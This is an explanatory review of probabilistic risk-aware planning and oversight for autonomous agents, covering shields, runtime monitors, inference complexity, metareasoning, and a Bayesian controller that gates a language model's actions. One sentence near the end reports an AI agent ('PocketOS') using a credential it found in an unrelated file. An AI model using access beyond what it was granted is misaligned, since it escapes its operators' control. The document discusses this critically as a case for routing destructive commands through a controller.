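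During the search, the planner averages each action's failure estimates the same way it averages the scores. It then compares each average with an adjustable limit, keeping a separate limit for each belief state. With a target of 1%, the limit rises by 99 small units whenever the search tries an action whose estimated risk is above it, and falls by one unit otherwise. The limit stays within the range of risks found among the actions tried, so at least one action always qualifies. If the limit falls below the designer's target, the planner uses the target instead, so the limit it applies can be looser than the target but never stricter.

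Moss and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent must move towards a light to locate a target accurately, then stop near the target. In the second, an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid another aircraft. In the third, an agent must inject carbon dioxide underground without a leak. The table shows the share of 100 runs that ended in failure.

| Method | Stopping at a target (limit 1%) | Aircraft avoidance (limit 1%) | Carbon storage (limit 5%) |
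|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| The same with a fixed limit | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Tree search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| The network's choice of action, without search | 1% | 0% | 6% |

A fixed limit led to many more failures than one that can loosen. One likely reason is that the planner gives a score of zero to any action that exceeds the limit. If every action exceeds it, they all tie, and the planner can't rank a slightly risky action above a terrible one. Loosening the limit restores the ranking.

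The last row matters when an agent has little time to decide, because the network alone earned only slightly less average reward on each task than the network with search (12.88 against 13.07 on the first). Most of the useful computation had happened during training, before the agent had to act. How well this works depends on how closely the training simulations resemble the situation the agent later meets.

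A hundred runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 1%, because a system that failed 3% of the time would still get through 100 runs without a failure about once in 20 attempts. Moss and colleagues also acknowledge that the adaptive limit may miss its target when the planner relies on approximations. The comparison with penalties is more convincing. On the first task, they tested a similar planner that subtracted a penalty for failure, using penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero gave a better combination of reward and safety than this planner did at every penalty tested.

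### Removing unsafe actions in advance

A shield is a filter that removes actions before the planner can choose them. Sheng and colleagues require the agent to reach its goal with probability 1 and to enter an unsafe state with probability 0. Before the agent starts, their program computes the winning region, which contains every set of possible states from which some policy can meet both requirements. The shield then blocks any action that might take the agent outside this region.

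In their example, a robot crosses a grid of slippery squares and overshoots by one square 20% of the time. Based on its sensor readings, it could be in the second or third square of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. If it moves east from the third square, it may slide into the obstacle, so the shield blocks that move. The shield would do so however unlikely the third square was, because its decision depends only on which states are possible.

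A shield can check the agent's options once before each search or check every action during the simulations. The second approach usually scored better because the planner estimates an action's value only from safe futures. For large problems, the researchers also divided the map into rooms and calculated a winning region for each. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs for a shield that combined both ideas.

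| Task | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Seconds per step, no shield | Seconds per step, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 9 × 9 grid | 1.9 | 974 | 964 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Travelling with limited fuel, 12 × 12 grid | 192.1 | −199 | 934 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| Collecting rocks, 9 × 9 grid | 1.9 | 1,008 | 540 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

With the shield, no run entered an unsafe state. On the fuel task, the shielded robot was also faster and scored far higher, because it no longer wasted time on routes where it would run out of fuel. On the rock task, which has 1.2 million states, the score fell by almost half. For that task, the program hadn't finished calculating a shield for the whole map after an hour.

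However, the unshielded planner lost only 5 points for hitting an obstacle and earned 1,000 for reaching the goal, so a planner that maximised the score would accept many collisions to arrive sooner. The results therefore don't show how an unshielded planner with a realistic penalty would compare. The shield's guarantee is also limited to the states represented in its set of particles. With 10,000 particles, a state that has a one in 100,000 chance of being the true one is missing from the set about 90% of the time.

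For the cleanup agent, a shield against permanent loss would block deletion even if the log contained no reads, since someone may still need the directory and the backup may fail. If the agent tested the backup and it worked, permanent loss would no longer be possible in the model, and the shield would allow deletion. A shield suits problems where a check can rule out harm completely. It works poorly when evidence lowers the risk gradually, because it treats a risk of one in a million the same as a risk of one in two.

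Sheng and colleagues describe a less strict alternative from other researchers. An expert writes a rule without an exact threshold, such as "move fast if the aisle is probably clear", and a program sets the threshold using records of the robot's earlier behaviour. In their example, the robot usually moves fast if the probability of clutter is below 7%. However, the learned threshold may preserve mistakes from the earlier behaviour.

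### An inspection drone

*A Bayesian Approach to Risk-Based Autonomy, with Applications to Contact-Based Drone Inspections* (Rothmund, Thieme and colleagues, 2023) describes a decision system for a drone that inspects storage tanks. The drone presses an ultrasound probe against a tank's metal wall to measure its thickness, since thin spots may be a sign of damage. A measurement can fail because the surface is rusty, because the probe is broken or by chance. The drone can't observe the cause directly, but has to decide whether to try again, move on or ask for maintenance.

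The system is a dynamic decision network, which is a dynamic Bayesian network with the agent's choices added. Before each attempt, it receives a laser scan showing how flat the surface is. Afterwards, it receives two more inputs: whether the probe obtained data and how closely the drone followed its planned path. The network adds one time step per decision instead of updating at a fixed rate.

The drone compares its options by how much time they take. A normal inspection takes half a minute and a slow, safer one takes a minute. Uncontrolled contact with the wall adds an average of 20 minutes after a normal attempt and 10 after a slow one. Skipping a point adds 10 minutes because a person then has to measure it. Full maintenance takes 60 minutes, but the system divides this by the 30 inspections it expects before the next maintenance, or 2 minutes per inspection.

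If P is the chance of obtaining data and q the chance of uncontrolled contact, a normal attempt has an expected cost of

0.5 + 20q + 10(1 − P).

The drone should try if this is below 10, which means P must exceed 5% plus twice q. A 6% chance of success justifies an attempt when there is no risk of contact, but a 10% risk of contact raises the required chance to above 25%. If a slow attempt were just as likely to succeed and to cause contact, it would be the better choice whenever q exceeded 5%.

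In the first of four simulated scenarios, the probe is broken. The drone fails three times at the first point, skips it, and does the same at the second. After failing again at the third point, it requests maintenance. The initial probabilities explain the delay. About 30% of surfaces never yield data, while the drone has only a 3% chance of starting out unable to collect any. If the network considered only these complete failures, the probability that the drone was at fault would be 9% after one bad point, 26% after two and 53% after three. The probability rises because three unusable surfaces in a row are unlikely, which makes a single shared cause more plausible.

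After maintenance, the third point yields data. The system then revises its beliefs about the past and now considers the two skipped surfaces less likely to have been bad. The drone returns and measures both successfully. A filter that kept only the present belief state couldn't do this, because it wouldn't record how likely each cause was at each earlier attempt. The cleanup agent could use the same method. If it learned in the evening that a virus scanner had run all morning, it could return to directories it had left alone because of the reads in their logs.

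In the second scenario, the drone also drifts off its path. Because the drift suggests it might hit something, the drone doesn't retry at the first point and uses the slow method at the next. In the third, it skips surfaces that the scan rates as poor and makes one slow attempt on those rated medium. In the fourth, a long run of successes ends with a failure, and the drone refills the tank of gel that the probe needs.

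These behaviours look sensible, but the researchers didn't compare the system with a simpler one. They acknowledge that a list of fixed rules could produce similar results in a problem this small, and expect the network to be more useful when there are more causes to distinguish. All the results come from simulation, and the probabilities are example values chosen with the drone's manufacturer, ScoutDI. One researcher is a shareholder and board member there, and another worked there part-time. The calculation also slows with every time step. Keeping only the latest steps solves that, but the drone then can't revise its beliefs about points it visited long ago.

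### An inland vessel

*A POMDP model-based online risk mitigation method for autonomous inland vessels* (Dhyani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines a Bayesian network with a POMDP. The vessel steers itself along rivers and canals, with a human available to step in. The network has six inputs: the communication link, limits on the waterway, traffic, the health of the navigation sensors, weather and speed. Each input has two or three levels, and each level has a fixed risk, such as 10% for light weather, 55% for moderate and 90% for rough.

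The network multiplies these risks to obtain broader ones. In the test scenario, the satellite positioning sensor is faulty and the weather is rough. The risk of having too few safe routes is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.9, or about 27%. Multiplying makes sense if all three problems must occur together to cause trouble. If any one of them is enough, the right figure is 1 − 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.1, or about 98%. When risks are multiplied, adding another danger can only lower the result.

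The network is only loosely linked to the POMDP, because the researchers looked at the network's results and then used their own judgement to assign the probability that each recovery action would work. They list this reliance on expert judgement as a limitation. The POMDP plans by tree search and chooses among six actions: limping home, switching to a control method that tolerates the fault, holding position, calling a human, moving away from the quay and other vessels, or slowing down.

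The table shows the options in two dangerous situations. The last column is the probability-weighted average of the two rewards.

| Situation | Action | Chance of success | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little room around the vessel | Hold position | 90% | 5 | −10 | 3.5 |
| Too little room around the vessel | Call a human | 95% | 3 | −10 | 2.35 |
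| Too little room around the vessel | Move away | 75% | 5 | −10 | 1.25 |
| Shallow water | Slow down | 85% | 10 | −10 | 7.0 |
| Shallow water | Call a human | 95% | 3 | −10 | 2.35 |

Tree search selected holding position in the first situation and slowing down in the second. Anyone could have chosen the same actions from the last column, so the scenario was too simple to show what a POMDP adds.

The rewards also determine how the vessel balances efficiency against safety. Calling a human has the highest chance of success in both situations, but Dhyani and colleagues gave it a low reward to discourage the vessel from depending on its crew. In shallow water, the vessel therefore chooses an action with a 15% chance of failure over calling a human, which has a 5% chance. Failure leaves the risk of collision or running aground in place, yet its penalty is only as large as the reward for slowing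 down successfully. If the penalty were above about 57, calling a human would be the better choice.

In the test, the vessel updated its belief state and search tree after each batch of 1,000 simulations, and 5% of its observations were false. Dhyani and colleagues ran 20 batches, covering 15 complete attempts. The vessel recovered after one action in ten attempts and after two in the other five. This is weak evidence of safety because, under the researchers' own probabilities, about 3% of attempts with these actions should end in failure, which leaves a 62% chance of 15 successes in a row. The test took place entirely in simulation, and the paper doesn't report how long an update takes.

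### Risk estimates for a self-driving car

The drone and the vessel compare several actions, while a runtime monitor only estimates risk as the agent runs and intervenes when the estimate crosses a threshold. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues) builds such a monitor around bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how a common event can turn into an accident. The diagram has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle, and accidents on the right. Between them are barriers, which are measures that can stop the chain.

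For the simulated car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier is the neural network that steers the car and should slow it in time. If that fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, and emergency braking is the second barrier. The expected collision rate is

rate of threats × P(the controller fails) × P(the brakes fail).

Suppose the car meets one threat a minute, the controller fails in 10% of cases and the emergency brakes fail in 20%. The collision rate is then 0.02 a minute. If the radar breaks, the emergency brakes can't detect anything, and the rate rises fivefold to 0.1 a minute. A monitor that only measured how the car was driving would miss this increase, because the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

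ReSonAte updates these probabilities from the weather, known faults, and the output of detectors that check each of three cameras for blurred or blocked images. Another detector measures how much the scene differs from the neural network's training images. Each risk estimate averages 0.3 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, plus the time the detectors need. Hartsell and colleagues say that such systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds.

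The monitor sets a maximum rate for each level of severity, which works like a separate chance constraint for each kind of harm. Dhyani and colleagues criticize methods that reduce risk to a single number because a frequent scratch could receive the same value as a rare fatal crash. If a rate exceeds its limit, the system can take a simple emergency action, such as stopping the car or, in the researchers' second example, bringing an underwater vehicle to the surface. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is, and the monitor doesn't compare stopping with alternatives.

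Hartsell and colleagues tested the car in 46 simulated scenes and reported a strong correlation between estimated risk and collisions over 600 runs. They plot estimated and observed collision rates for six of the scenes. These rates ranged from about 0.4 to 2, and the two never differed by more than 0.3 in any scene. In another scene, they made the camera images much brighter after 27 seconds, and the car crashed at 38 seconds. If a monitor had detected the change immediately, the car would have had 11 seconds to stop.

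The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently once the monitor has accounted for the conditions it measures. Rain can impair both the cameras and the radar, but the formula accounts for this because rain is one of the inputs. If the designer left out a power loss that could disable both at once, the estimate would be far too low.

The rate of rare accidents is also hard to estimate from simulations. The researchers ran 300 random scenes and counted how often the controller failed to slow for another vehicle. They then estimated the failure rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials so that the estimate is never zero. If a much better car had no failures in 300 scenes, the rule would put its failure rate at 1 in 302, even if the true rate were one in a million. The estimate would then depend more on the number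 of simulations than on the quality of the car. Hartsell and colleagues suggest directing future simulations towards the rare combinations of faults and bad conditions in which accidents happen.

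## Reaching an answer before the deadline

The networks so far have been small enough to solve by hand. In a network with hundreds of variables, working out a probability may take more time than the agent has. The agent then needs a faster method, a way to tell when a rough answer is good enough, and something safe to do if no answer is ready in time.

### Why exact answers can take too long

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Roughly, a method that was fast on every Bayesian network would also provide a fast way to solve a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found such a way, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

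The proof works because a network can encode such a puzzle, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A puzzle might have 100 switches and a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off", and the task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. The network gives each switch a 50% chance of being on and includes variables that check each condition and whether they all hold. The probability that they all hold is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so calculating that probability solves the puzzle.

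Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* that guaranteeing the accuracy of an approximate answer is also NP-hard. According to *Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook by Poole and Mackworth, this is true even if the guarantee only keeps the error below 50 percentage points. To see why, assume that all the conditions hold and ask how probable it is that switch 1 is on. The answer is 100% if the switch is on in every solution and 0% if it is off in every solution. Even a very rough estimate is enough to tell these cases apart, so someone could use such estimates to set the switches one by one and arrive at a solution.

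Both results describe the worst case. Dagum and Luby later found a sampling method that is fast and very probably accurate, as long as no value's probability varies too much between the rows of its table. In the table for the virus scan, the chance of reads ranges from 1.11% to 98%, a ratio of about 88. If nothing ever read an abandoned directory without a scan, the lowest figure would be zero and the guarantee would no longer apply. Huggins concludes that near-certainty is what makes inference hard. This is a problem for software agents because much of what happens on a server follows strict rules. For example, a program can't open a file without permission.

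### Networks that are easy

Variable elimination makes many networks manageable by removing one variable at a time. Suppose the agent can't open the access log, but a monitoring program flags directories that seem to be in use. The program flags 90% of directories with recent reads and 5% of those without. 10% of old directories belong to an active project, and someone needs 41% of these and 1% of the rest. The variables form the chain project → need → reads → flag. The agent sees that a directory is flagged and wants the probability that someone needs it.

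1. Remove the project. The probability of need is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 5%, the usual prior.
2. Remove the reads. The program flags 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73% of needed directories and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the others.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. The answer is 0.05 × 0.73 ÷ (0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.135) = 22.2%, so the agent should ask the owner.

The agent never had to list all 16 combinations of the four variables. That saves little work here, but a chain of 21 variables has over two million combinations, and elimination needs only about 80 multiplications for it.

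The order in which the agent removes variables affects how large its tables get. Suppose one scanner run affects the logs of 20 directories. If the agent removes the scan first, it needs a table with at least a million entries to describe how all 20 logs vary together. If it removes the logs first, it never handles more than three variables at once.

Treewidth measures how hard a network is to solve when its variables are removed in the best order. It is defined on the graph made by linking any two parents that share a child and ignoring the direction of the arrows. The variables are removed from this graph one by one, and each time the removed variable's neighbours are linked to one another. Each order has a largest number of neighbours that any variable had when it was removed, and the treewidth is the smallest such number over all possible orders. It is 1 for the chain and 2 for the scanner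 network. The largest table covers one more variable than the treewidth, so if each variable has two values, the table has about two million entries at a treewidth of 20 and two trillion at 40.

Finding the best order in which to remove variables is also NP-hard, according to CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, so programs use rules of thumb, such as removing the variable with the fewest neighbours first. A designer can test such a rule before deployment to see how large the tables get. If they are too large, the agent needs one of the remedies below.

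### Doing the work in advance

Compilation does the slow part of the calculation before the agent starts. The most complete form stores the best action for every combination of observations. Ten yes-or-no observations need 1,024 entries, but 30 need over a billion. A more compact form stores the sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the answer, so the agent only has to fill in the evidence and do the arithmetic, which takes a predictable time. Both forms are less flexible, because someone has to compile the network again if the designer discovers a new cause of reads.

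Caching stores answers the agent has already calculated. In *Bounded Conditioning*, first presented in 1989, Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper (2013) suggest storing results for common or important evidence and using idle time to prepare for evidence that will probably arrive next. However, a stored answer can go out of date. The 1.16% that the cleanup agent calculated from a log with no reads justifies deletion for only about 82 minutes.

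### Sampling and rare harms

An agent can also estimate a probability by sampling. It draws a random value for each variable, parents before children, and repeats this many times. Its estimate is the share of samples in which the harm occurs. The agent can stop at any time, but the estimate isn't exact, and halving its typical error takes four times as many samples.

Plain sampling can miss rare harms or overestimate their probability, as with the planner's simulated deletions. A harm with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 samples, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will contain no cases. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true risk takes about 100,000 samples.

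The agent can't easily tell in advance how many samples it needs, because the number depends on the probability it is trying to find. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even determining whether a finite number is enough is NP-hard. A finite number is enough only if the probability is above zero, and checking that is the same problem as the switch puzzle.

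Importance sampling draws rare harms more often than they occur, then weights the samples to correct for this. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone needs a directory and a 10% chance that its backup fails, so deletion carries a 0.1% risk of permanent loss. The agent instead samples each event with a probability of 50%, so about a quarter of its samples end in permanent loss. It gives each of these a weight of (1% ÷ 50%) × (10% ÷ 50%) = 0.004, and 25% × 0.004 gives the correct 0.1%. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 5.5% of the true risk. Plain sampling would need about 333,000 samples to be as accurate.

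An agent can multiply 1% by 10% without sampling, but sampling also works when a harm depends on a long series of events. However, someone has to know roughly how the harm comes about. If a missing encryption key can also make a backup useless, and the designer leaves that possibility out of the samples, the estimate will be too low however many samples the agent draws. It will also look precise, because the samples give similar results.

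### Bounds that tighten with time

Anytime methods give an answer whenever the agent interrupts them, and a better one if it waits. Bounded conditioning, an anytime method from Horvitz and colleagues, gives a lower and an upper bound on a probability. It fixes the values of a few variables so that the rest of the network becomes easy to solve. It calculates the probability of each combination of fixed values, called a context, then solves the network for each context in turn, starting with the most probable.

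The directory network shows the arithmetic, though it doesn't need this method. Suppose the log shows reads and the agent doesn't know whether a virus scan ran. Given the reads, there is a 67% chance that one did. If so, the probability of need is 5.4%, which contributes 0.67 × 5.4% = 3.6% to the answer. The agent hasn't yet solved the other context, in which no scan ran, so that could contribute anything from 0 to 33%. The probability of need therefore lies between 3.6% and 36.7%. This already rules out deletion, which is best only below 2.5%. Solving the second context gives the exact probability, 29.6%.

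Horvitz and colleagues tested the method on a network of 37 variables for intensive-care medicine. It had 108 contexts, and each took about five seconds on the computers of the time, so an exact answer took nine minutes. The gap between the bounds shrank roughly exponentially, so most of the improvement came early.

The bounds tighten faster when the contexts' probabilities are more unequal. Fixing 15 yes-or-no variables gives 32,768 contexts. If each variable has a 75% chance of taking one value, independently of the others, the most probable 15% of contexts account for 85% of the total probability. If each chance is 50% instead, all contexts are equally probable, so 15% of them account for only 15% of the total, and the agent has to solve nearly all of them to get a narrow range.

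In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013, first published in 1991), Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledge that other algorithms, including exact ones, could solve their medical networks sooner than bounded conditioning. The bounds it provides are useful when the deadline may arrive before any exact method finishes.

### Thinking as an action with a cost

An agent that can stop computing early has to decide when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) reports that I. J. Good, writing about chess, and James Matheson both proposed in 1968 that computation should be chosen like any other action. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory that applies the value of information to the agent's own calculations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises the theory, in which the value of a computation is the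 expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the utility lost by computing. The agent acts when no further computation has a positive value.

Suppose the agent has established that the probability that someone needs the directory is between 1% and 2%. Deletion has the highest expected utility at any probability below 2.5%, so the agent should stop refining the estimate and delete the directory. An agent with a 0.1% cap on the probability of permanent loss can also stop, but it should archive the directory, because deletion breaks the cap whenever the probability that someone needs it exceeds 1%.

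If the bounds run from 1% to 4%, the threshold is exactly in the middle, at 2.5%, where deleting and archiving both have an expected utility of 6.375. For each percentage point away from the threshold, the wrong choice loses 1.2 points of expected utility. At either end of the range it loses 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 points, so more computing can gain at most 1.8 points, and the agent should stop if continuing would reduce utility by more than that.

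The expected gain from an exact answer is smaller than the maximum. Horvitz and Rutledge treat every value between the bounds as equally likely. On that assumption, the agent makes the wrong choice half the time and loses 0.9 points on average when it does, so an exact answer is worth 0.45 points. If the 3-point penalty for archiving reflects half an hour's delay, computing the exact answer is worthwhile only if it takes less than four and a half minutes. If the two actions still look equally good when time runs out, archiving is the sensible choice because a mistake in the model would do less damage.

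Hay and colleagues prove that, on average, the best policy takes no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. If an exact answer is worth 0.45 points and each step costs 0.05, the average can't exceed nine. A single decision may take far more steps, though. In one of their examples, the option that looks better keeps changing as simulations run, and there is no limit on how many simulations the best policy might run.

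Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop computing too early, just as it can make one skip checks that are useful only in combination. Suppose the bounds are 0.5% and 3.5%, and one more step will narrow the gap by half a point. The midpoint is 2% and can rise to at most 2.25% after the step, so the agent would delete regardless of the result. A one-step calculation therefore gives the step no value, although an exact answer is worth 0.2 points. Hay and colleagues show that the opposite error, computing for too long, doesn't occur, because the best policy also keeps computing whenever the one-step calculation favours it.

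### How urgency changes the answer

Horvitz and Rutledge applied these ideas in Protos, a program that alternates between tightening its bounds and checking whether to continue. Each second of delay can add to an untreated patient's risk of dying, and Protos can measure this added risk in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate death. In one case, the program had to decide whether to recommend a dangerous treatment for a severe breathing problem. It stopped after 20 seconds and advised against the treatment. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it continued for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold for treating.

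In another case, a patient had either heart failure, which calls for removing fluid, or too little blood volume, which calls for adding it. The wrong treatment could kill the patient. Protos computed for 115 seconds before it recommended treating heart failure. The researchers then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which raised the rate at which the right treatment lost value from 0.1% to 0.8% a second. Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before its bounds had established which treatment was better. At the higher rate, waiting 115 seconds would have lost about 60% of the treatment's value.

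Urgency didn't always shorten the computing time. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases where a faster loss of value made Protos compute for longer, because the threshold moved with the bounds and stayed between them. In other cases, the program kept estimating a benefit from the next step while the patient's prospects got steadily worse. They attribute some of this behaviour to the program looking only one step ahead. All the cases were simplified, and one of the two researchers supplied the medical judgements, so the tests show how the method behaves but not that it would help patients.

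### Deciding how long to decide

Deciding whether to keep computing also takes time. The agent could ask whether that calculation is worthwhile, then whether asking is worthwhile, and never reach a decision. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) cites this infinite regress as a reason to reject the approach as a model of agents with limited resources. Even one extra level can be too hard to solve exactly. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, shows that choosing which deliberation to do is NP-complete in some simple settings.

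Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask how to divide a fixed amount of time between planning the reasoning and carrying out the solution. The usual answer is to spend very little time on planning. Horvitz had argued in 1987 that experiments or rules of thumb must limit the planning.

A fixed policy for the directory could tighten the bounds until neither 2.5% nor 6.7% lies between them, and archive the directory if that hasn't happened after ten steps. Each check takes a few comparisons. The designer can spend weeks finding out whether ten is a good limit, because no decision is due during that time.

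*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, gives this answer a theoretical basis. It seeks the program that does best on a given machine over the situations it will meet, instead of the ideal deliberation for each decision. The designer picks the program, so the program needs no further reasoning to justify its method, and the regress ends. But a policy that does well on average may stop too early in an unusual case, where severe harm is more likely to go unnoticed. A designer can reduce this risk by allowing more steps when the stakes are high, for example when no backup exists.

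### Each option has its own deadline

In the cases so far, delay makes every choice gradually worse. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) calls this urgency and distinguishes it from a deadline. Delay does little or no harm before a deadline, but a lot of harm after it. The agent may be unsure when the deadline is. The best action can change as time passes, partly because different actions have different deadlines.

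Bin Firoz (2025), a PhD student writing on a University of York blog, describes decision making for autonomous driving as an unsolved challenge. Timing makes it difficult. In an invented example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second detects an object on the road 100 metres ahead that may be an empty box or a piece of metal, and another car will soon close the gap in the next lane.

| Option | What it needs | Latest start |
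|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | The gap, which closes in 1 second | 1.0 seconds |
| Brake gently | 67 metres | 1.7 seconds |
| Brake hard | 25 metres | 3.75 seconds |
| Drive over the object | Nothing | 5 seconds |

If the car takes two seconds to identify the object, it can no longer change lanes or brake gently. If it takes four, it will hit the object whatever it decides. The car therefore needs a default action that starts automatically if it has not decided in time. Here the default would be to brake hard after about 3.5 seconds, which leaves a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond.

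A default must be ready before the agent needs it. Horvitz describes stored rules that don't improve with more computing but are available almost immediately, so under severe time pressure they can be more useful than any calculated answer. The default also has to remain safe. Braking hard is dangerous when a lorry is close behind, so a car that brakes by default should keep checking that braking is still safe while it identifies an object.

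The cleanup agent loses its safe options before it loses the option to delete. Suppose a database needs the space by 18:00, the owner goes home at 17:00, and archiving takes 40 minutes. The agent can ask the owner until 17:00 and start archiving as late as 17:20, but it can delete until almost 18:00. If it keeps refining its probabilities until 17:30, it must either delete the directory or let the disk fill up. A good default is to start copying the directory to the archive at 17:15 if the owner hasn't answered. Copying destroys nothing, so the agent can keep computing while it runs.

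### How language models spend their reasoning time

Language models reason by writing text, so longer reasoning delays the action. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that in conventional training, the environment stays still while the model reasons. Such training does little to teach a model that a good answer can arrive too late.

Agents can combine fast and slow reasoning to meet a deadline. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) presents AgileThinker, an agent that reasons briefly to react and at length to plan. It consistently did better than agents using only one kind of reasoning as tasks became harder and time shorter. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests agents in real-time games, where Mario may keep moving towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. Between attempts, a slow model reasons about how to improve a fast model's play,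 so its reasoning doesn't delay moves during the game. Like compilation, this method does the slow work beforehand. It suits tasks that an agent can try again, but would be less useful for an action that can't be undone, such as a permanent deletion.

Another remedy, tested in *Settle* (2026), is to train a model to stop reasoning once its answer no longer changes. The trained model was 7.03 percentage points more accurate than the original model cut off at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it used 6.8% fewer tokens. A stable answer can still be wrong, and more reasoning won't help if the model lacks a fact that only the owner knows.

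*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models also fail to ration a limited amount of reasoning across questions. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and whether it is worth attempting. With a tight limit on total tokens, this raised mathematics scores by up to 417% over the best comparable method. A relative gain this large suggests that the other method scored very low.

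*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) comes closest to the theory of Russell and Wefald. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty for each token. At a penalty of 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The method first learns to predict how the reasoning will turn out and then fits the stopping rule to the penalty, so a designer can change the penalty without relearning the predictions. However, this scoring treats all mistakes alike, so an unnecessary question to the owner would count as much as the loss of the only copy of a directory.

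*Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses a limit on the error rate to determine when a model stops reasoning. The designer chooses the acceptable rate, much as with a chance constraint, and a set of test problems is used to find how confident the model must be before it stops. The model also stops early on problems that look unsolvable. But the limit treats all errors alike, so an agent that got 5% of its decisions wrong would satisfy a 5% limit even if every error was a mistaken deletion.

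## A Bayesian controller around a language model

A language model that decides when to stop reasoning usually has no numerical estimate of the loss from a mistaken deletion. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose leaving such decisions to a separate program, a Bayesian controller. The language model still reads files, writes code and answers questions. The controller tracks probabilities about the task and chooses whether to query a model or tool again, act, stop, or escalate to a person.

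### The model reports and the controller decides

The controller tracks only the facts its decision depends on, such as whether someone needs a directory. It treats each message from a language model as noisy evidence about those facts, like a sensor reading in a navigation system.

Suppose a language model reads the access log and reports no recent reads. It gives this report for 95% of logs that contain none and, by mistake, for 10% of logs that contain some. The controller should then expect the report for 27% of needed directories and 86.5% of unneeded ones. The report lowers the probability that someone needs the directory from 5% to 1.62%. An error-free reading of the log would have lowered it to 1.16%.

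The controller can't simply use a language model's next-word probabilities as the probability that a statement is true. "Nobody uses this directory" may be a very likely continuation even when the model has little information about who uses the directory. A model can also give each phrasing of an answer a low probability when the phrasings together have a high one.

Another option is to make the language model itself Bayesian, with a probability distribution over all its parameters. Papamarkou and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding at present, and they cite evidence that such distributions become less informative as networks grow. They argue instead for a Bayesian controller around the model and offer design patterns for it, which they call starting points rather than finished algorithms. They report no end-to-end test of a controller.

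The controller updates its belief about each possible state of affairs y with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × P(message given y)^α

The exponent α is a reliability weight. The update follows the ordinary Bayes' rule when α is 1, ignores the message when α is 0, and moves the belief in the same direction but less far when α is in between. With an α of 0.5, the report of no reads would lower the probability that the directory is needed only to 2.9%, and the agent would archive the directory instead of deleting it.

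The separation protects the directory only if the language model can't delete files without going through the controller. The PocketOS agent found a credential in an unrelated file and used it. A controller could have prevented this only if every destructive command had to pass through the controller.

### Deciding what to do with a piece of code

Papamarkou and colleagues illustrate the design with an assistant that writes a Python function from a description. One agent writes candidate code and another retrieves similar examples. A safety checker looks for dangerous operations, and a test runner executes the tests. The controller tracks the probability that the current candidate would pass every test. The paper gives formulas but no numerical values, so the numbers below are invented.

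1. The controller starts with a prior. If 60% of earlier candidates passed, the odds are 1.5 to 1.
2. It picks an agent to query, provided that the expected benefit of the message exceeds its cost. Here it picks the safety checker, which finds no problems.
3. A small statistical model, fitted to past tasks with known results, converts the message into a probability. Suppose 75% of candidates with such a report passed, which is odds of 3 to 1.
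4. The controller divides by the prior odds to find what the message adds. The report has doubled the odds. Without this division, every message would count the prior again.
5. It raises that factor to the checker's reliability weight and updates its belief. With a weight of 1, the belief becomes 75%.
6. It compares its options again. If a message from the retrieval agent would justify 80% by itself, it multiplies the odds by 4 ÷ 1.5, or 2.67, and the belief rises to 88.9%.

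Suppose working code earns 10 points, broken code loses 20 and running the tests loses 1. If p is the probability that the code works, returning it untested scores 10p − 20(1 − p) on average. Testing first scores 10p − 1 on average, because the controller discards code that fails. The controller should therefore return the code untested when p is above 95%, discard it untested when p is below 10%, and run the tests for values in between, such as 88.9%.

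Suppose another agent reads the same retrieved examples and repeats the retrieval agent's judgement. If the controller counts this as new evidence, its belief rises to 95.5% and it returns the code without running a worthwhile test.

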